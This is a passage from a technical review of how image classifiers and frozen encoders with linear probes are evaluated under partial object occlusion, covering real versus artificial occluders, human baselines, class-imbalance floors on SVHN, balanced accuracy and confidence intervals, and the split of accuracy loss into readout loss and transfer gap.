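Patches are easy to produce, but in ordinary photographs branches, fences or other animals hide the object. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using a new dataset called IRUO, which contains about 88,000 images from videos, in 23 classes. The dataset has three occlusion levels, based on how much of the object is hidden rather than how much of the image: none, up to 50%, and more than 50%. The paper also includes artificial versions, made by adding boxes or pasted objects to the unoccluded images. All the networks had trained on ImageNet, and their final training used only unoccluded images from IRUO.

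The table shows accuracy for four of the networks when more than half of the object is hidden. Swin is a transformer, trained here with Mixup, which blends pairs of images. ResNeXt-50 is a convolutional network related to ResNet-50.

| Network | Unoccluded | Real occluders | Black boxes | Zebra-print boxes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mixup | 89% | 60% | 79% | 75% | 73% |
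| ResNeXt-50 | 81% | 50% | 57% | 27% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 47% | 54% | 41% | 41% |
| ViT | 80% | 48% | 26% | 16% | 35% |

The type of occluder can change accuracy by 30 points in the same network. Swin's accuracy is 79% with black boxes but 60% with real occluders, so the first figure would be a poor predictor of the second. Not all of that difference comes from the occluder, because the images with real occlusion are different photographs and may be harder in other ways. Sometimes the occluder belongs to the same class as the target, such as one cat in front of another.

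The order of the networks was more stable. Across 14 combinations of network and training method, Kassaw and colleagues found similar rankings for all six types of occluder and concluded that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when comparing models. Their statistical test supports only the weaker claim that the rankings are related. ViT, a clear exception, ranked eighth when real occluders hid up to half of the object and eleventh when they hid more, but last with every artificial type at both levels. Artificial occluders can probably identify large differences between encoders, but close results need checking with real ones.

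### Human accuracy as a lower bound

Probe accuracy may fall simply because too little of the object is visible for anyone to name it. Human accuracy gives a rough idea of how much information remains. If people name 80% of a set of covered images correctly, the best possible classifier must get at least 80%, because it could give the same answers. A probe that gets 60% on the same images is therefore at least 20 points below what the visible parts allow. The best classifier could also do better than people, who may overlook usable information.

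Kassaw and colleagues collected labels from 20 people on a selection of IRUO images with real occlusion, and excluded the two least accurate.

| | Unoccluded | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |

People lose almost 15 points between the first and last columns, so we shouldn't expect a network's curve to be flat. ResNet-50 is 19 points behind people on unoccluded images and 21 points behind when most of the object is hidden, so little of its deficit is specific to occlusion. Each level has only 184 images, so the sampling error of a single accuracy is about three points, which is as large as Swin's deficit under occlusion.

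The gap between people and Swin depends on what covers the object. In two smaller experiments with five people each, the gap was small for solid grey boxes at high occlusion levels, but much larger for grids and slanted lines that hid similar shares of the object. It was also larger for occluding squares of up to 4 pixels than for squares of 8 or 16. Fine patterns leave visible fragments all over the object, which people seem to combine better than Swin does. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that small occluders disrupt too many of a transformer's patches.

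In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) tested 27 people and 24 networks on the same photographs in 16 categories. Circular masks left between 7% and 100% of each image visible. Several networks were more accurate than the people on the occluded images, especially those trained on both images and text, so the best network gives a tighter lower bound on achievable accuracy than the people do. But the people had only 200 milliseconds to look at each image, which probably lowered their scores. Many networks trained on images alone tended to answer "clock" or "bottle", whose shapes resemble the masks, so missingness bias also occurs with circular masks.

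The way an object is covered affects how well people detect it, too. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* describes a finding that people detect an object much better when something visibly covers part of it than when the same part is simply deleted. Its explanation is that a deleted part counts as evidence against the object, while a visible occluder accounts for the gap. A human lower bound therefore applies only to the type of cover those people saw.

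Smith, Mansfield and colleagues (2025), in *Neural representation of occluded objects in visual cortex*, used both conditions in a brain-imaging study of 21 people that closely resembles the clean-probe test. They trained linear classifiers on brain responses either to whole objects or to objects with parts deleted, then tested them on responses to objects partly hidden behind others. In early visual areas, training on the deleted versions worked better, which suggests that responses there reflect the visible fragments. Training on whole objects worked better in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage. Comparing deleted and occluded versions would also help with artificial encoders, because the visible part stays the same whether or not the occluder is present.

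### What a paper needs to state

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett found no standard size or position for the covering patch in the literature, so readers can't fill in missing details from convention. To make an accuracy curve reproducible, a paper needs to give:

- **Image and patch size.** The paper should give the patch size in pixels and say whether the image was resized before covering. Jain and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels, so their 16 × 16 patches correspond to only about 2.3 × 2.3 original pixels.
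- **Occlusion level.** This can be an exact share of the image, a probability for each patch, or a share of the object. For a probability, the standard deviation of the covered area should be included.
- **Position.** Patches may be scattered, connected, or aimed at informative regions, in which case the method for finding those regions matters. For a transformer, the paper should also state whether the patches align with the network's own.
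- **Fill value.** "Zero" is not enough. It means black on a scale from 0 to 1, mid-grey on the scale from −1 to 1 that Deperrois and colleagues used, and the mean colour if the program has already subtracted the mean. If the test drops tokens, no fill value applies, and the paper should say so.
- **Random draws.** Naseer and colleagues averaged five runs for random covering. Using the same masks for every encoder makes comparisons fairer, and publishing the masks or the random seed lets others repeat them.
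- **Earlier exposure.** The paper should describe any covered images in the encoder's training, including their patch sizes and fill values.

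## The accuracy that remains when nothing is visible: unbalanced test sets and chance level

Accuracy stays above zero even when the fill completely covers every test image, because the probe still predicts a class and is correct for some images. This remaining accuracy, called the floor, depends on how common each class is in the test set, and it can affect the curve well before the images are fully covered.

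### Why the floor equals a class share

With a constant fill, all fully covered images are the same image x₀, such as a plain grey square. An encoder that involves no randomness at test time turns x₀ into a single vector, z₀ = E(x₀), and the probe gives that vector a single label:

k₀ = argmax_k (Wz₀)_k

Every test image therefore gets the label k₀, which is correct for the images of class k₀ and wrong for all others. If s_k is the share of class k in the test set, then

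floor = s_k₀

Encoder quality affects the floor only through the choice of k₀. The same argument applies to a vision transformer with all its patch tokens dropped, because the remaining input is identical for every image.

CIFAR-10 has exactly 1,000 test images per class, according to *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017). The floor is therefore exactly 10% for any encoder, trained or untrained, including the dreaming model of Deperrois and colleagues. The last point of a CIFAR-10 curve is useful mainly for finding programming errors. If it is 9.7%, some patches may have stayed visible, or the encoder may still be using a random training step such as dropout.

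Some fills differ from image to image, for example when the program draws a random colour for each one. The probe may then give covered images different labels, but the labels have nothing to do with the true classes. If q_k is the share of covered images that the probe assigns to class k, the expected accuracy is

A = Σ_k q_k s_k

A constant fill is the special case in which one q_k equals 1. On a balanced test set every s_k is 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so the sum is 1/K for any set of predictions. The formula does not hold if the fill depends on the image. For example, filling each photograph with its own average colour would turn many ship images blue, and a probe could use that colour to classify them.

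When the program covers each patch independently, some images are completely covered before the occlusion level reaches 100%. At a probability of 90%, about one in 850 images of 32 × 32 pixels is completely covered with 4 × 4-pixel patches, but almost one in five is with 8 × 8-pixel patches. With large patches, the points just before the end of the curve therefore already partly reflect the floor, which is the accuracy on completely covered images.

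### Chance level on SVHN

SVHN, the dataset of house-number digits, is unbalanced. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (Hope, Abdrakhmanova and colleagues, 2020) lists the class shares, rounded to whole percentages. The training row below covers 62,257 of the 73,257 training images.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
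| Training | 7% | 19% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Test | 7% | 20% | 16% | 11% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 6% |

Hope and colleagues print the shares without naming the digits, so it may be unclear which share belongs to which digit. The original SVHN files label the digit 0 as 10, which would put it last, while PyTorch's *SVHN* loader relabels it as 0, which puts it first. The table is based on the assumption that the shares are in PyTorch's order. They then fall steadily from 1 to 9, as one would expect of house numbers, since streets start at 1 and end at different points.

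Depending on the label of the grey square, the SVHN floor can be anywhere from about 6% to about 20%. "Chance level" is therefore ambiguous on this dataset. It could refer to at least three ways of guessing, which the formula for A covers with different choices of q_k:

| Way of guessing | Expected accuracy | CIFAR-10 | SVHN test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class equally often | 1/K | 10% | 10% |
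| Each class as often as it occurs | Σ_k s_k² | 10% | about 12% |
| Always the most common class | max_k s_k | 10% | about 20% |

The third is the majority-class baseline, the highest accuracy anyone can expect without information from the image. The floor can't exceed this baseline, and reaches it only if the probe labels the grey square as a 1. A probe that labels it as a 9 ends at 6%, well below uniform guessing, but this doesn't mean its encoder is worse.

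Deperrois and colleagues give 18.9% as the majority-class baseline on SVHN, but they seem to have calculated it from the training labels. The digit 1's share of the test images rounds to 20%, so always answering 1 must be correct for at least 19.5% of them. Hope and colleagues divided the training images into three parts, in which the digit 1 makes up 10%, 19% and 19%. Allowing for rounding, its share of all 73,257 training images is between 18.4% and 19.4%, a range that includes 18.9%.

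The error is at most about a point, but it matters at the end of the curve. A probe that labels every grey square 1 would score at least 19.5% and appear to beat the baseline, despite having no information about the digits. To avoid this, the baseline has to come from the same images as the accuracy.

Averaging over several networks can hide how accurate each one is when nothing is visible. Suppose two of four networks label the grey square as a 1 and two as a 9. Their average accuracy is 13%, although no single network has that accuracy, and the standard error is about four points. The error bars of Deperrois and colleagues are too small for such a split, so their four networks probably chose the same digit, or digits that are about equally common.

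### Which label the covered images receive

The label the probe assigns to the grey square depends on how the encoder and the probe respond to an input unlike their training images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the outputs of neural networks often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best prediction possible without information about the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

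On SVHN, these probabilities would be 19% for the digit 1, about 15% for the digit 2, and so on. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, so a network whose outputs have fully reached the constant predicts 1 every time, rather than predicting digits in proportion to their frequency, and its accuracy equals the majority-class baseline.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with convolutional networks and transformers. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy and blurred photographs, drawings of familiar objects, and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The better the classifier did, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant.

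On balanced datasets, this trend has a simpler explanation. If all the scores shrink towards zero, the softmax function gives every class the same probability, which matches the class shares. Two other experiments count against this explanation. In the first, networks predicted a quantity together with its uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs instead of shrinking. In the second, networks predicted the reward for each possible answer to a CIFAR-10 image. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer earned 0. The constant solution is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. As Kang and colleagues added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards these values, and declining became the best option more and more often.

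Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants. When they rotated handwritten digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 images, the weighted part shrank in the later layers as the rotation or noise increased. A smaller share of the signal lay in the directions to which the weights respond strongly. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, leaving only the constants, the output was close to the constant solution. They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on drawings.

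In their mathematical analysis of a simplified network, the final constant term depends on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore reflects the class shares only if those examples contain the classes in similar proportions.

Adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to cause errors, were an exception. They produced larger signals than ordinary images and moved the outputs away from the constant. Scattered noise pixels did the same in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An occluder could have a similar effect if its edges resemble a feature of some class, as with the black rectangles that led CIFAR-10 networks to predict trucks.

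Kang and colleagues studied whole networks rather than clean probes on frozen encoders, and they did not test covered patches. A frozen encoder trained without labels can't have adapted its constants to the class shares. Only the probe has trained on the labels, so any preference for common classes has to come from the probe's weights or from a constant c_k that it adds to each score.

Suppose a probe has such constants, and the constant for the digit 1 exceeds the constant for the digit 9 by log(0.19/0.06) = 1.15, the log ratio of their frequencies. For an intact photograph of a 9, the weighted sum for the 9 exceeds that for the 1 by 3, so the total score for the 9 is still higher by 1.85. If occlusion shrinks z to a third of its length without changing its direction, the difference between the weighted sums falls from 3 to 1. This is less than 1.15, so the probe labels the photograph as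 a 1.

If a probe has no constants, shrinking z doesn't change its labels, because all scores are multiplied by the same factor and the highest stays the highest. The probe of Deperrois and colleagues has no constants, so shrinking alone can't move its labels towards the digit 1, though a change in z's direction still could. If the training vectors have a nonzero average μ, the scores Wμ act much like constants, and fitting W can adjust them to favour common classes. This effect is probably weak in the dreaming model, because its training pushes the average of each entry of z towards zero.

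When the fill value is 0, covered pixels contribute nothing to the first layer's weighted sums, so z₀ for a fully covered image comes entirely from the encoder's constants. An encoder without constants would produce a z₀ of zero and ten tied scores, and the label would depend on how the program breaks ties. Many programs choose the first class, which on SVHN would usually be the digit 0, giving an accuracy floor of 7%.

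A clean probe's drift towards common classes therefore has to be measured for each combination of encoder and probe. Encoding one fully covered image shows which label the probe predicts when nothing is visible, and counting the predicted labels at each occlusion level shows where the drift begins.

### How drift towards a common class raises accuracy

Drift can improve accuracy long before the image is fully covered. This invented example uses 10,000 test images from three digit classes, and half of the images are 1s. The two tables show how probes on two encoders, A and B, label these images at the same intermediate occlusion level.

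| Encoder A | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 | Labelled 9 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 images of 1 | 4,800 | 100 | 100 | 96% |
| 3,000 images of 2 | 1,800 | 1,100 | 100 | 37% |
| 2,000 images of 9 | 1,300 | 100 | 600 | 30% |

| Encoder B | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 | Labelled 9 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 images of 1 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 3,000 images of 2 | 600 | 1,950 | 450 | 65% |
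| 2,000 images of 9 | 400 | 300 | 1,300 | 65% |

The probe on encoder A is more accurate, with 6,500 correct labels (65%) compared with 6,250 (62.5%) for encoder B. But it labels 7,900 of the 10,000 images as a 1, including most of the 2s and 9s, so its 96% accuracy on the 1s is a poor measure of how well the representation separates them from the other digits. The probe on encoder B correctly labels about two thirds of the images of each digit.

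The effect is smaller on SVHN, where the most common digit makes up only a fifth of the test set, but it can still change a ranking. Suppose the probe recognises a share r of the images in every class and guesses the label of the rest, and let q_k now be the share of these guesses that goes to class k. Then

A = r + (1 − r) Σ_k q_k s_k

If a probe recognises r = 40% of the digits and guesses the rest, its accuracy is 52% when every guess is 1, 46% when the guesses are spread evenly, and about 44% when every guess is 9. A better encoder with r = 45% and evenly spread guesses reaches 50.5%, so it ranks below the encoder whose probe recognises fewer digits but guesses 1 for the rest. Differences in guessing alone could therefore produce a six-point gap between two SVHN curves, which is about as much as the dreaming model gained on intact SVHN images from its NREM phase.

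On a balanced test set, the last sum in the formula is always 1/K, so the choice of guesses does not affect accuracy. CIFAR-10 is therefore the safer of the two datasets for comparing the middle of the curves.

### Balanced accuracy and balanced test sets

The simplest remedy on SVHN is balanced accuracy, which gives each class the same weight:

BA = (1/K) Σ_k n_kk / n_k

Here n_k is the number of test images in class k, and n_kk is the number of those that the probe labels correctly. In the example with three digits, encoder A has a balanced accuracy of 54.2% and encoder B 63.3%, so the ranking reverses. If the probe gives every image the same label, it gets one class entirely right and all the others entirely wrong, so balanced accuracy is 1/K. On SVHN the floor is therefore 10%, whichever label the probe gives the grey square. If the probe recognises a share r of each class and guesses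 the rest, balanced accuracy is r + (1 − r)/K, which doesn't depend on which labels it guesses either.

*Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018) uses this measure because a classifier that always predicts the majority class can have a high overall accuracy while misclassifying every example of the rare classes. One of its datasets, which contains clothing images, has imbalances of up to 4,162 to 1. SVHN's ratio of only about 3 to 1 is enough to produce the difference of several points calculated above.

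Balanced accuracy depends more on the rare classes, which have fewer images and therefore larger random errors. If a_k is the share of class k that the probe labels correctly, the standard error is

SE = (1/K) √( Σ_k a_k(1 − a_k)/n_k )

For SVHN, with half of each class correct, this gives a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for plain accuracy. The increase is negligible here, but it would be considerable on a test set with only a few images of some classes. Plain accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who wants to read real house numbers, in which 1s are common, because they need to know the share of all digits that the system gets right. For that purpose, a tendency to answer 1 when the image is unclear is useful.

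A second option is to balance the test set by drawing the same number of images from each class. SVHN has 26,032 test images, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, and about 1,600 of them show the rarest digit, so a balanced subset would contain roughly 16,000. The expected plain accuracy on this subset equals the balanced accuracy on the full test set. Any other measure calculated on the subset is balanced too, but the researcher loses almost 40% of the images. All encoders and occlusion levels need to use the same subset, or differences between the chosen images will add to the differences between the encoders.

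Both methods balance only the test. A probe trained on unbalanced labels may still favour common classes, which would lower its balanced accuracy. To find out how much of this drop comes from the labels rather than the encoder, a researcher can train a second probe on equal numbers of images per class and compare the two.

Balancing does not always make much difference. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and found that existing classifiers lost between 3 and 15 points of accuracy on them. Class imbalance was one possible cause, since ships made up only 8% of the new images instead of 10%, so Recht and colleagues also built an exactly balanced version. The weaker classifiers gained around 0.3 points on it, and the best classifier's drop did not change. An earlier version of the paper, *Do CIFAR-10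 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), reports a gain of 0.32 points for one network, which still fell 7.6 points short of its original accuracy, and 0.66 points for an older network, which fell about 10 points short. The balanced version also drew on a wider range of image keywords, so the gains may not come entirely from balancing the classes.

The difference between plain and balanced accuracy shows why imbalance had so little effect there:

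A − BA = Σ_k (s_k − 1/K) a_k

The difference is large only if the class shares are unequal and the probe is much more accurate on some classes than on others. In the new CIFAR-10 images, the share of ships was two points too low, and the classifiers did well on most classes. If a classifier labels 95% of ships and 90% of everything else correctly, adding the missing ships raises its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Occlusion makes the class accuracies more unequal, until one class is at 100% and the rest are at 0%. If the probe labels every fully covered SVHN image as 1, the difference is about ten points. So even if imbalance has little effect on accuracy for intact images, it may have a larger effect as occlusion increases.

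### Curves for individual classes

Plotting a_k against occlusion level for each class shows drift. Most of the curves fall as occlusion increases, but if the predicted labels drift towards a class, its curve levels off or rises and reaches 100% at full coverage. The overall accuracy curve can look smooth even when some class curves rise and others fall.

These plots also need curves showing the share of all predictions that goes to each class. In the three-digit example, encoder A's 96% accuracy on the 1s is weak evidence of recognition, because the probe labels 79% of all images as a 1. The divergence D that Sridhar and colleagues use to measure missingness bias condenses the prediction shares into one number, but it does not show whether the favoured class is common or rare in the test set, which determines whether the drift towards that class raises or lowers accuracy.

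Curves for single classes are also noisier. On CIFAR-10, each is computed from 1,000 images, which gives a 95% margin of error of up to about three percentage points. With 100 or 1,000 classes, as in many current datasets, a single plot would have too many curves to read. A researcher could then show only the classes whose share of the predictions grows most.

### Subtracting the floor

Another common correction rescales accuracy so that the floor becomes 0 and perfect accuracy stays at 1:

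A′ = (A − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the probe recognises a share r of the images and guesses on the rest as it does when images are fully covered, then A′ equals r. On SVHN, with a floor of 20%, an accuracy of 52% gives an A′ of 40%, which matches r in the earlier calculation.

The result depends heavily on the floor subtracted. If both encoders have the same floor, such as the majority-class baseline, rescaling can't change their order. In the three-digit example, a shared floor of 50% turns encoder A's 65% into 30% and encoder B's 62.5% into 25%, so encoder A still leads for the wrong reason.

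Using each encoder's own floor can change the order, but it makes the whole curve depend on the label the probe gives to one grey image. If the probe on encoder B labels that image as a 9, its floor is 20% and its rescaled accuracy is 53%. If it labels the image as a 1, its floor is 50% and its rescaled accuracy is 25%, although all 10,000 predictions at the intermediate level are the same. The guesses at that level may also follow a different pattern from the single label at full coverage. The corrected accuracy would then be too high or too low, and could be negative.

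Rescaling works better with balanced accuracy, because the floor is then always 1/K:

BA′ = (BA − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This gives 31% for encoder A and 45% for encoder B. The correction also makes datasets with different numbers of classes easier to compare, since 0 always means chance level. It multiplies both random errors and differences in accuracy by 1.11 for ten classes and 1.5 for three.

### Confidence intervals

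Near the floor, two curves often lie only one or two percentage points apart, so a comparison needs a margin of error. Recht and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain every true accuracy reasonably compatible with the number of correct labels. For an accuracy of 90% on 2,000 images, the 95% interval runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. With 10,000 images, the interval extends at most about one point on either side of the measured accuracy, and with SVHN's 26,032 images, about 0.6 points. These intervals account for the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

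When the images are fully covered, the usual interpretation of a confidence interval no longer applies. For an accuracy of 10% on 10,000 images, the interval runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%, but the floor on CIFAR-10 is exactly 10% because the dataset's designers put the same number of images in each class. On SVHN, the floor is the predicted class's share of the test set, which also has no random error for a given label and test set.

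For two encoders tested on the same images, separate intervals exaggerate the uncertainty of the difference, because an image that is hard for one encoder tends to be hard for the other. What matters is the number of images on which only one of them leads to a correct label. If this happens b times for the first encoder and c times for the second, out of n images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

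SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose probes on two encoders reach accuracies of 52% and 50% on the same 10,000 images, where only the first probe is correct on b = 800 images and only the second on c = 600. The standard error of the difference is then 0.37 percentage points, about half the 0.71 points it would be if each encoder were tested on separate images.

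## Why accuracy falls: lost information or a misplaced decision boundary

A probe trained on clean images can mislabel an occluded image for two reasons. The representation may no longer encode the class in a form that any linear probe could decode. Or the class may still be linearly decodable, but occlusion has shifted the representations so that the original probe's boundary is in the wrong place.

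In the earlier car and ship example, half-covering a car moved its representation from (3, 1) to (1, 1.5), across the clean probe's boundary at z₁ = z₂. Suppose intact ships lie near (1, 3) and half-covered ships near (0.5, 3). The boundary z₂ = 3z₁ then separates half-covered cars from half-covered ships without error, so the information is still present and only the clean probe's boundary is wrong. If half-covered ships also lay near (1, 1.5), no boundary could separate the two classes, and retraining the probe would not help.

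### Splitting the fall into two parts

A matched probe can tell these cases apart. Let A₀ be the clean probe's accuracy on intact images, C(p) its accuracy at occlusion level p, and M(p) the accuracy of the matched probe at that level. Then

A₀ − C(p) = [A₀ − M(p)] + [M(p) − C(p)]

The first bracket is the readout loss, the part of the fall that retraining the probe does not recover. The second is the transfer gap, the part that it does recover. The numbers in this table are invented:

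| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probe, intact images | 80% | 80% |
| Clean probe, half-covered images | 45% | 45% |
| Matched probe, half-covered images | 65% | 48% |
| Readout loss | 15 points | 32 points |
| Transfer gap | 20 points | 3 points |

The two encoders have the same clean-probe accuracy at both occlusion levels. But fitting a new probe could raise accuracy on half-covered images by 20 points with encoder A, and by almost nothing with encoder B.

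The readout loss combines evidence missing from the image with evidence that the encoder discards or leaves in a form a linear probe can't use. Another encoder's accuracy, like human accuracy, can show what accuracy the visible parts still allow, provided both encoders receive the same images and masks. Encoder A shows that the half-covered images support at least 65% accuracy, so encoder B's 17-point shortfall is due to the encoder, not the images.

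Matched probes also learn how common each class is, which can inflate the transfer gap on an unbalanced dataset. On fully covered SVHN images, a matched probe would always predict 1, the most common digit. If the clean probe always predicts 9, the transfer gap is about 14 points, even though neither probe has any visible digit to use. Balanced accuracy removes this gap.

### Classifiers tuned to one occlusion level

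In *OASIC*, a master's thesis on recognising partly hidden military tanks, Gijzen (2025) fine-tuned eleven copies of a classifier, each on images with a fixed share covered in grey, from 0 to 100%, and tested every copy at every level. The classifier consists of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and a small network with one hidden layer. The first two columns of accuracies below come from Gijzen's published grid of training levels against test levels, and the other two come from applying the decomposition to them.

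| Share covered | Trained on intact images | Trained at the test level | Readout loss | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% | 71.2% | – | – |
| 20% | 62.4% | 70.5% | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| 40% | 50.1% | 60.9% | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 27.6% | 54.0% | 17.2 | 26.4 |
| 80% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| 90% | 5.1% | 30.0% | 41.2 | 24.9 |

When a fifth of the image is covered, the transfer gap accounts for nearly all of the fall in accuracy. The readout loss makes up a growing share as more of the tank is covered, and it is the larger part at 90%.

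These figures are for whole networks, not linear probes. Gijzen first trained only the small network, then trained it together with the last three layers of DINOv2, and finally trained everything. The transfer gap therefore includes the effect of retraining the encoder, and a matched probe on a frozen DINOv2 would probably recover less. The test set has only 41 photographs, so the sampling error of a single accuracy can reach about eight points, and the trend down the table is stronger evidence than any one row.

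Training at one occlusion level lowered accuracy at the others. The copy trained with 80% of the image covered reached 40.7% at that level but only 19.0% on intact images. Another copy, trained with the covered share drawn at random between 0 and 80%, reached 39.7% at 80% occlusion and 65.9% on intact images. This copy was far more accurate on intact images and only one point less accurate under heavy occlusion, so the specialised copy's poor result came from its narrow training, not from an unavoidable conflict between the two tasks.

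*OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026), a later paper of the same name, reports similar specialisation on photographs of 196 types of car. Networks trained on images with coverage from zero up to some maximum did best near that maximum. The paper's method therefore estimates how much of each test image is covered and passes the image to the network trained for that level. This worked better than using any single network. In the thesis, however, one network trained on everything from 0 to 90% coverage did almost as well once more than 40% of the image was covered.

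### From occluded images back to intact ones

Training on heavily occluded images does not always hurt accuracy on intact ones. In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) used small pictures of clothing from four classes, in which one item partly hides another. Classifiers trained only on items that were 50 to 75% hidden were more accurate on intact items than on similarly hidden ones. A plausible reason is that a classifier trained on changing fragments has to learn several cues for each class, and an intact picture shows all of them. A classifier trained on intact pictures can rely on a single cue, which an occluder may hide.

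Several differences could explain why Gijzen's copy trained with 80% of the image covered did so badly on intact images. Kang, Midler and colleagues used 50,000 training images instead of 205, varied the occlusion level, and measured it as a share of the object rather than of the image. The effect was also milder at moderate occlusion levels in Gijzen's results. The copy trained with half the image covered scored 56.4% at that level and 53.7% on intact images.

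Kang, Midler and colleagues report that accuracy drops by about 20% in the other direction, from intact training images to occluded test images. The comparison they cite includes only accuracies on images that were 10 to 60% occluded, so the drop is probably the difference between classifiers trained on intact images and classifiers trained on occluded ones. That difference is a transfer gap for whole networks. None of the classifiers was linear. The feedforward ones had three convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 512 units, and the recurrent ones, which process an image in several steps and feed earlier results back in, were no simpler.

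The same study tried to close the gap by restoring the input instead of retraining the classifier. Its model, Recon-Net, receives a picture of the occluded item and a separate picture of the item in front. It estimates 62 numbers that describe the occluded item, uses an image generator to turn them into a complete picture, and compares this picture with the inputs to improve the estimate. It repeats this for five steps, though most of the improvement comes in the first few. Classifiers trained only on intact items were almost as accurate on the restored pictures as classifiers trained on occluded items were on the occluded ones. Training a classifier on the restored pictures improved accuracy only slightly, so little transfer gap remained.

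Kang, Midler and colleagues present this as a model of how feedback in the brain might move the representation of an occluded object back towards its unoccluded form. In the experiment, though, the representation is the 28 × 28 pixel image itself, not an encoder's z. The main results are for items in their standard position, and Recon-Net did much worse when the hidden item was randomly rotated or shifted.

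Other experiments in the study suggest that information about the occluder helps. Recurrent networks recognised the hidden object better when they had to name the occluder first. In an online test, 41 people identified the hidden object in 76.5% of trials when they had just viewed the occluder by itself, and in 72.5% when they had just viewed an unrelated object. A deep feedforward network was nearly as accurate as the best recurrent one, so recurrence is not essential for good accuracy. An encoder may be able to correct for an occluder, but only if it represents the occluder.

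### Completing the representation of a frozen encoder

Nguyen and Nguyen did something similar with frozen encoders and linear probes. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder together with a predictor, which estimates the features of hidden patches from those of the visible ones. Researchers normally discard the predictor after training, but Nguyen and Nguyen used it to fill in the features of the covered patches, then averaged the features of all patches to obtain z.

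Nguyen and Nguyen covered a central rectangle of 64, 144 or 196 of an image's 256 patches (25%, 56% or 77%) and fitted a matched probe at each level. They then trained a mixed-level probe on images from all three levels. They used two datasets, ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, and Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds, with 7,680 images for training the probe and 1,920 for testing it. The predictor of one model, I-JEPA, also worked with encoders from other families after a linear map, fitted on 500 images, converted their features to I-JEPA's. The table gives accuracies on Stanford Dogs, averaged over three runs. CLIP is an encoder trained on images and captions, and MAE is an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden patches.

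| Encoder | Features and probe | 25% covered | 56% covered | 77% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Encoder alone, matched | 50.6% | 33.0% | 15.9% |
| | With predictor, matched | 51.8% | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| | With predictor, mixed-level | 51.0% | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| DINOv3 | Encoder alone, matched | 72.4% | 58.6% | 39.0% |
| | With predictor, matched | 69.7% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| | With predictor, mixed-level | 68.9% | 60.9% | 59.1% |
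| MAE | Encoder alone, matched | 47.9% | 30.9% | 15.6% |
| | With predictor, matched | 46.3% | 32.0% | 25.2% |
| | With predictor, mixed-level | 41.6% | 32.4% | 27.4% |

A large readout loss does not prove that the information is gone. Matched probes on the encoders alone lose a lot of accuracy, and by the decomposition most of this is readout loss. But the predictor recovers much of it, using only what the encoder computed from the visible patches. The predictor can add general knowledge from its own training, but not evidence about this particular image. On ImageNet-9 with 77% covered, I-JEPA's accuracy rises from 75.9% to 98.1% with its own predictor. The patch features therefore contained evidence worth at least 22 points that a linear probe on their average could not use.

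That conclusion assumes that the mask hides the covered patches from the encoder, which should be checked. The largest mask leaves only a frame one patch wide, yet with the predictor, CLIP's features still identify the breed of about half the dogs, as many as when a quarter of the image is covered. Nguyen and Nguyen's formula masks the image before encoding it, but they also describe setting patch tokens to zero. If they did this only after the patches had exchanged information through self-attention, the visible features would contain information about the hidden area. A simple test is to replace the hidden pixels with those of another image, since z should stay exactly the same if the mask works.

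The mixed-level probe did about as well as the matched ones. Across six encoders, both datasets and all three levels, their accuracies differed by at most 2.2 points, except for MAE on lightly covered dogs, where the mixed-level probe was 4.6 points worse. The mixed-level probe had a slight advantage in this comparison because it trained on three versions of every image.

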